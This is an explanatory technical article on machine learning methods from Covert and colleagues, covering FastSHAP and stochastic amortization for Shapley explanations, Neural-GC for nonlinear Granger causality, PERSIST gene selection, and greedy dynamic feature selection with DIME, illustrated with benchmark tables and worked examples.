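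Images are a better case for FastSHAP, because both the models and the number of features are large. Jethani and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches and used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. True Shapley values would have taken too much computation, so they tested whether each method had found the informative patches. The exclusion score measures a classifier's accuracy as the top-ranked patches are removed (lower is better), and the inclusion score measures it as those patches are added (higher is better). Each cell in the table lists CIFAR-10 first.

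| Method | Exclusion | Inclusion | Training (minutes) | Explaining 1,000 images (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 694 / 146 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP with zeros | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.77 | none | 454 / 1,090 |
| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 362 / 73 | 460 / 586 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.74 | none | 0.38 / 0.30 |

FastSHAP had the best exclusion scores, though on Imagenette its lead over GradCAM, a popular gradient-based method, was within the margin of error. KernelSHAP with a surrogate had the best inclusion scores.

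FastSHAP is not necessarily more accurate than KernelSHAP in general. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with the SHAP library's default settings. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Stochastic Amortization* that the default for 196 features is 2,440 samples, whereas they used a million samples per image for their own reference values. So the KernelSHAP estimates in the comparison were rather noisy. Jethani and colleagues also left out the sum correction for images, so those explanations needn't add up to the prediction.

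### When training pays for itself

KernelSHAP with zeros takes about 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 65 seconds per Imagenette image, while FastSHAP takes a few thousandths of a second. FastSHAP has to be trained first. Dividing its training time by the time saved per image shows that it takes less time overall after about 1,530 images for CIFAR-10 and 135 for Imagenette.

Comparing FastSHAP with the surrogate version of KernelSHAP is fairer, because both methods explain the same game. Both also need a trained surrogate, and FastSHAP's training time appears to include training it. Counting only FastSHAP's additional training, the break-even points are about 720 and 125 images.

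So a hospital that wants to explain 50 scans is better off using KernelSHAP, while a service that explains thousands of images a day could make up FastSHAP's training time on the first day. Anyone who needs an instant answer has a reason to train an explainer even if it takes more time in total. Speed is a poor reason to prefer FastSHAP to GradCAM, however, because GradCAM needs no training and is so fast that FastSHAP would have to explain about two million CIFAR-10 images to make up its training time.

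Training also requires data, but FastSHAP still beat most of the other methods with a quarter of the Imagenette training images and remained competitive with a tenth of them.

### Explanations that are wrong without warning

Good accuracy on average doesn't guarantee a good explanation for a particular patient or image. If KernelSHAP's estimate is poor, its confidence intervals are wide and the user can run it for longer. FastSHAP returns a single set of numbers with no error bars, and nothing in its output shows whether the input resembles the training data.

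If the explainer's raw values add up to something far from v(D) − v(∅), at least some of them must be wrong. A small gap doesn't show that they are all right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The software's correction always makes the sum equal v(D) − v(∅), so users who rely on the corrected output can only make this check if they record the gap first.

A method called selective explanations tries to detect the inputs on which a trained explainer is likely to be inaccurate, and uses extra computation to improve those explanations. This trades some speed for reliability, and it still depends on detecting the right inputs. For important decisions, it would also be sensible to compare the explainer's results with KernelSHAP's on a random sample of cases.

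### Training on noisy answers

FastSHAP trains its network with a special loss that doesn't require correct Shapley values as labels. Stochastic amortization instead uses rough estimates as labels and trains the network with ordinary squared error.

This works because random errors average out. If a network is trained on the labels 2 and 8 for the same input, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 5. In practice, each image has one noisy label, and the averaging happens across similar images. But if the labels are systematically too high, the network learns values that are too high. Covert and colleagues therefore recommend estimators with little or no bias. When they tried a fast estimator with a known bias, the network learned poorly, as they had predicted.

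They tested the idea on Imagenette, again with 196 patches per image. Even with labels from 512 KernelSHAP samples, the network's predictions were much closer to the reference values than the labels were. Across the label qualities they tried, its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, at least ten times as many as the labels used.

They also compared the two approaches with equal computation. One ran KernelSHAP with 2,440 samples for each image, and the other used 2,257 samples per label and the remaining computation for training. Training gave lower errors for every dataset size they tried, from 250 images to 10,000. The network is therefore useful even to someone who already has KernelSHAP estimates for a whole dataset, because training on them removes noise with little extra computation.

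Stochastic amortization and the older FastSHAP were about equally accurate with equal computation, so accuracy is not a reason to switch. But stochastic amortization is simpler, and it also works for other quantities that have suitable estimators, such as data valuation, which scores each training example by how much it helps the model. Covert's amortized-valuation repository covers only data valuation. The code for explaining predictions is in Chanwoo Kim's amortized-attribution repository.

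Data valuation takes even more computation than explaining predictions, because each evaluation requires training a model on a different part of the data. On CIFAR-10, Covert and colleagues made five random evaluations per training image. These rough scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values, and a network trained on them reached 0.81. On two tabular datasets, the benefit was small with 250 examples and grew as the number approached 10,000. The researchers acknowledge that the method can fail when the labels are very noisy, and that it's hard to know in advance how much computation the labels will require to reach a given accuracy.

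## Neural-GC and the feature selection code: learning which inputs to use

Covert has also published code that trains new models and selects their inputs, rather than explaining existing models. None of it computes Shapley values. Neural-GC finds which time series help forecast which others, PERSIST picks a short list of genes to measure, and dynamic-selection selects what to measure next for each patient.

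### How Neural-GC drops a time series

One time series Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other's future. If rain keeps cyclists at home for a day or two, past rainfall improves a forecast of bicycle rentals, so rainfall Granger-causes rentals. Umbrella sales can also Granger-cause rentals if the data leave out rainfall, even though reducing umbrella sales wouldn't increase rentals.

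The classical test fits a linear model and checks which coefficients are zero. If people cycle less in both very hot and very cold weather, the coefficient for temperature may be close to zero even though temperature matters a lot. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) replaces the linear model with neural networks. Covert is a co-author, and the Neural-GC repository contains the code.

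The simplest model, the cMLP, uses a separate feed-forward network to forecast each series. Each network takes the last K values of every series as input. If a single network made all the forecasts, they would share a hidden layer, and rainfall could affect every forecast once it fed into that layer. With separate networks, the model can drop rainfall from the forecast for rentals and keep it in the one for river levels.

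The network for series i minimises its forecast error plus a penalty:

$$\sum_t \big(x_{t,i} - g_i(\text{past values})\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \lVert W_j \rVert$$

W_j contains all the first-layer weights attached to series j. With five past days and ten hidden units, that is 50 weights. The penalty depends on the group's norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which tends to push all 50 to zero together. If they reach zero, the forecast can't depend on series j. The forecast can also be independent of series j when the weights are nonzero, because their effects can cancel out in later layers, but Tank and colleagues expect the penalty to steer the network away from such solutions.

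Neural-GC follows each gradient step with a proximal step, which subtracts a fixed threshold from each group's norm. Gradient descent alone would leave the unwanted weights small but not zero. At a threshold of 0.3, a group with norm 0.8 shrinks to norm 0.5, so every weight in it is multiplied by 0.625. A group with norm 0.2 is below the threshold, so all its weights become zero. They can become nonzero again if a later gradient step pushes the group's norm above 0.3.

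The cMLP has three versions of the penalty. Tank and colleagues compared them on simulated data with 20 series, giving the network 5, 10 or 20 past values of each series. They scored each version by AUROC, the probability that a real link ranks above a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Penalty | What it removes | 5 lags | 10 lags | 20 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | A whole series | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.842 |
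| Group sparse group lasso | A whole series, or any single lag | 0.902 | 0.885 | 0.874 |
| Hierarchical | A whole series, or all lags beyond some point | 0.945 | 0.935 | 0.943 |

The hierarchical penalty applies the proximal step to nested groups. With three lags, it first shrinks lag 3, then lags 2 and 3 together, then all three. If each lag starts with a norm of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3, the norms of lags 1, 2 and 3 fall to about 0.23, 0.10 and 0.04. Older values therefore stay in the model only if they are quite useful, so a user can choose a large K without losing much accuracy.

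The repository's other two models, the cLSTM and the cRNN, are recurrent networks that differ only in the type of recurrent cell. They read the series one time step at a time and carry a memory forward, so they don't need a maximum lag. Both use the group lasso. Because a recurrent network uses the same input weights at every time step, zeroing a series' weights removes that series entirely but can't show which lags matter.

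### Tests on simulated and real series

Tank and colleagues tested the cMLP and cLSTM on a linear system and on Lorenz-96, a simplified climate model that becomes more chaotic as a forcing constant F increases. Each linear score comes from one simulation, and each Lorenz-96 score is an average over five simulations.

| Data | Time points | cMLP | cLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 500 | 0.935 | 0.636 |
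| Linear | 1,000 | 0.970 | 0.875 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 500 | 0.957 | 0.761 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.900 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 40 | 500 | 0.865 | 0.875 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 40 | 1,000 | 0.920 | 0.963 |

The cLSTM lost its lead on the most chaotic data in a later comparison. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, reran both models on ten Lorenz series with F = 40 and 500 time points, and got 0.984 for the cMLP and 0.896 for the cLSTM.

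A harder test was DREAM3, a set of five simulated gene networks with 100 genes and only 966 time points each. Tank and colleagues reported that the cLSTM had a higher AUROC than every rival on all five networks, and took this as evidence that neural networks can recover structure from little data. Zhou and colleagues reprint less encouraging later scores from another group, which range from 0.506 to 0.644 for the cMLP and from 0.519 to 0.629 for the cLSTM. The cMLP is ahead on two of the five networks, and some of the scores are barely better than guessing, which Zhou and colleagues blame on overfitting to the small number of observations.

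The real-data test used motion-capture recordings of two people exercising, with 54 joint angles and body positions. The cLSTM found links in both directions between the knees, and links running down each arm. These links make sense, but nobody has a correct graph to compare them with.

### Choosing the penalty strength

The AUROCs above come from sweeping λ, so they measure how well the method ranks possible links. A user with real data has to pick one λ and gets one graph. Covert, Tank and colleagues warn in the *Neural-GC* README that finding a good value can be difficult and slow. They suggest running several values in parallel, or starting each run from the previous one's solution.

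They also warn that training without the penalty and then adding it can give a different answer from using the penalty from the start. The loss has many local minima, and the two procedures begin in different places. A sensible check would be to repeat the analysis from several starting points and distrust any link that appears in only some of the runs.

The penalty also shrinks the weights of the series it keeps, which makes the forecasts worse. The repository includes classes that retrain the network on the selected inputs without the penalty.

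### Neural-GC as a baseline

Other researchers mostly use the cMLP and cLSTM as baselines for their own methods. Someone has put a copy of the code on PyPI as neuralgc. The package comes from a fork of Covert's repository, according to its page, *Neural Granger Causality*, which repeats the original README.

The documentation of CausalCompass, a Python benchmark of methods for finding causal links in time series, cites Covert's repository as the reference for its cMLP, which uses the hierarchical penalty by default. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 110,000 runs of 11 methods on data that broke the methods' assumptions in eight ways, such as measurement error, missing values and hidden common causes. No method was best in every scenario, but in most scenarios the best was one of four neural networks, a group that included the cMLP and cLSTM.

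Yi and colleagues also tested the cMLP with parts removed. A linear version stayed competitive on linear data but did much worse on nonlinear data. A version without the sparsity penalty did worse on both, so the penalty improves the graph as well as making it easy to read off.

The benchmark favors methods with many settings, because the main results use whichever settings scored best against the true graph. Yi and colleagues repeated the comparison with one configuration per method for all scenarios and reached essentially the same conclusions, though the neural methods were rather sensitive to their settings on linear data. Rescaling every series to run from 0 to 1, a routine step, also made all four neural methods perform much worse on nonlinear data.

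### Replacing the first-layer penalty

Zhou and colleagues criticise Neural-GC for needing a separate network for every series and for penalising the first layer, which they say limits how well the network can model complex interactions. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeat both criticisms in *Gradient Regularization-based Neural Granger Causality*.

Zhou and colleagues instead train one network for all the series and penalise its Jacobian, the table of derivatives measuring how much each forecast changes when each past value changes slightly. If a derivative is always zero, the forecast doesn't depend on that value. The penalty doesn't rely on any particular layer, so it works even when the series share a hidden layer. It also lets an LSTM distinguish between lags.

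On a linear system with 100 series, the better version of their method scored a perfect 1.000, against 0.940 for the cMLP and 0.845 for the cLSTM. On ten chaotic Lorenz series, it scored 0.995, against 0.984 for the cMLP. On simulated brain-scan data, one version scored 0.898 and the other 0.845, while the cMLP scored 0.875. The accuracy gain over the cMLP is therefore small on some problems, and the stronger reason to switch is that the method uses one network instead of many.

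A derivative only describes small changes around the observed values. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Regularized Neural Granger Causality*, argue that such local measures can miss wider dependencies, and propose a penalty based on Shapley values. Roudane (2026), in *shapneurgc*, an independent Python version, gives the formula for the effect of input j on forecast i, where J is the Jacobian:

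$$\phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[J_{ij}^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}\big[\,|J_{ij}J_{ik}|\,\big]$$

In a forecast with two inputs, each input's score is its squared derivative plus half the product of the two derivatives. If the derivatives are 2 and 1 throughout, the first input scores 4 + 1 = 5 and the second scores 1 + 1 = 2.

In Roudane's tests on 20 Lorenz series, this penalty scored only slightly higher than the Jacobian one, with AUROCs of 0.722 against 0.719 at F = 10 and 0.988 against 0.981 at F = 40. Using a faster random approximation made a much larger difference, lowering the AUROC at F = 40 to about 0.75 for either penalty.

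Roudane also tested ways to turn scores into a yes-or-no graph. On a simulated system with 30 real links out of 100 possible ones, the filter that Yang and colleagues recommend selected all 100, though its target was at most 10% false links. Roudane also refit the model on many stretches of the data and kept the links that recurred in at least 70% of them. This gave 29 links, 28 of them real. Users of Neural-GC could try the same approach, but it would require many more training runs.

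In *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs*, Poonia, Divo and colleagues (2025) build on the recurrent models, using a newer type of LSTM to capture relations over longer periods.

### PERSIST: a fixed list of genes

Some experiments measure gene activity in cells within intact tissue, but usually only for a short list of genes that the researchers choose in advance. PERSIST, which Covert, Gala and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Predictive and robust gene selection for spatial transcriptomics*, chooses the list using data from cells that other researchers have already profiled in full. It trains a network to predict the activity of all the genes while a mask gradually blocks inputs until only the requested number remain. Using 64 genes that PERSIST chose without cell type labels, a classifier could identify which of 113 types a mouse brain cell belonged to 74% of the time. A version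 that used the labels reached 81%. The chosen genes vary a lot between runs. In 32 runs with lists of 16, only four genes appeared in at least half the lists. The lists performed about equally well because many genes carry similar information, so a gene's absence from one list doesn't mean it is unimportant.

### Choosing the next test for each patient

A fixed list of features is wasteful when the most useful measurement differs from one case to the next. In an emergency room, blood pressure may be enough to diagnose one patient, while another needs a blood test. In *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, Covert, Qiu and colleagues (2023) train two networks to handle such cases. A policy network uses the results so far to select the next feature to measure, and a predictor network makes a prediction from the features measured up to that point. The code is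 in Covert's dynamic-selection repository.

The policy is greedy, so it picks whichever feature should help most right now. The ideal greedy choice is the feature with the highest conditional mutual information with the answer, which is the one that should reduce uncertainty the most. Computing this directly requires the probability distribution of every unmeasured feature, which is unknown. Covert and colleagues instead train the policy to minimise the predictor's loss one step ahead.

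To see why this gives the same choice, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of needing a breathing tube, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Test A will move the probability to either 90% or 10%, leaving 0.47 bits. Test B will move it to 70% or 30%, leaving 0.88 bits. With cross-entropy loss, the best possible predictor outputs the true probabilities, and its expected loss equals the remaining uncertainty. The information gained is 1 bit minus that loss, which is 0.53 bits for test A and 0.12 for test B. Since both tests start from the same uncertainty, the one with the lowest expected loss also provides the most information.

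Gradient descent can't train a policy that picks a single feature, because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves the pick unchanged. During training, the policy therefore makes a soft choice, for example 0.90 of blood pressure, 0.07 of pulse and 0.03 of body temperature. The software multiplies each feature by its share and passes the result to the predictor. Small changes in the shares then cause small changes in the loss, which gradient descent can use to improve the policy. A setting called the temperature controls how close the shares come to a single pick, and Covert and colleagues train at a series of temperatures. Before training the policy, they train the predictor alone on random sets of features, because an untrained predictor's loss doesn't indicate which features are useful.

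They tested the method on six datasets, three from emergency medicine. The table gives the AUROC averaged over budgets of one to ten features. The concrete autoencoder is a neural network that learns one fixed set of features for all cases, and opportunistic learning is a reinforcement learning method that chooses features separately for each case.

| Method | Spam | Particles | Diabetes | Bleeding | Breathing tube | Fluids |
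|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | 0.939 | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.726 | 0.845 | 0.866 |
| Concrete autoencoder | 0.923 | 0.928 | 0.959 | 0.707 | 0.831 | 0.794 |
| Top features by SAGE | 0.897 | 0.926 | 0.954 | 0.713 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Opportunistic learning | 0.859 | 0.692 | 0.831 | 0.606 | 0.744 | 0.781 |

The greedy policy performed best every time, but its lead over the best fixed list ranged from only 0.001 for diabetes to 0.033 for predicting who will respond to fluids. A fixed list is easier to use and check, which matters when the lead is small. The other methods that choose case by case, including two that estimate the information from sampled feature values, often did worse than fixed lists, so choosing separately for each patient only helps if the networks learn to do it well.

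The greedy policy reached almost 90% accuracy on handwritten digits using 10 of the 784 pixels, about 10 percentage points higher than the best competing method.

### DIME: estimating the information itself

The 2023 policy selects the next feature to measure but doesn't estimate how much it should help, so it can't be used to weigh benefit against cost or decide when to stop. DIME, the method Gadgil, Covert and Lee introduced in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), replaces the policy with a network that predicts how much each unmeasured feature will reduce the loss. If the predictor is as good as possible, the expected reduction equals the conditional mutual information. The training target is the predictor's loss before it receives a feature minus its loss afterwards, so DIME doesn't need the soft choices.

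DIME can then divide the information a feature should provide by the time or money needed to obtain it. If one test should give 0.5 bits and takes ten minutes, while another should give 0.2 bits and takes two, DIME picks the second because it gives twice as much information per minute. It stops when no remaining feature offers enough information for the time or money required. It therefore uses fewer tests on patients whose outcome no test could settle, which leaves more for other patients.

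Gadgil and colleagues found that DIME with this stopping rule beat the 2023 approach on both of their medical datasets, handwritten digits and three image datasets. On Imagenette, which has ten kinds of object, it reached nearly 97% accuracy using an average of about 15 of the 196 patches in each image. The 2023 approach was usually the closest competitor.

### When the greedy rule fails

Both methods look only one step ahead. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips, and the answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Seeing either one alone leaves the answer at 50–50, so each has zero information at the start, even though the two together determine the answer.

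Suppose there is also a feature C that agrees with the answer 60% of the time, which is worth about 0.03 bits. With a budget of two features, the greedy rule picks C first. A and B still have no information on their own, so whatever it picks second, it is right only 60% of the time. Measuring A and B would have made it right every time. If A, B and C were the only features, a budget of three would let it measure them all and always be right. But if there were ten independent features like C, it would measure all ten before A or B.

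DIME's stopping rule can make this worse. If only A and B are available, both score zero, so DIME stops before measuring either. More training wouldn't help. DIME tries random features during training, so it can learn that B provides a full bit of information once A is known, but the correct score for A at the start is still zero.

SAGE values handle this case better. With conditional sampling and a perfect model, A and B would each get about half a bit, because whichever comes second in the order determines the answer. Both would rank far above C, so a fixed list of the top two features would always give the right answer.

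Guarantees for greedy selection usually require diminishing returns, meaning that a feature never becomes more useful once others are known. Here B goes from useless to decisive once A is known. Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge that their problem lacks this property and that they can't guarantee DIME's performance. Reinforcement learning can in principle plan several steps ahead, but it did worse than the greedy methods in both papers' experiments. The real datasets there probably contain few pairs like A and B, or the reinforcement learning methods failed to find them. Someone who suspects that two tests are informative only together can make them a single feature with a combined cost, so that the greedy rule scores them as a pair.
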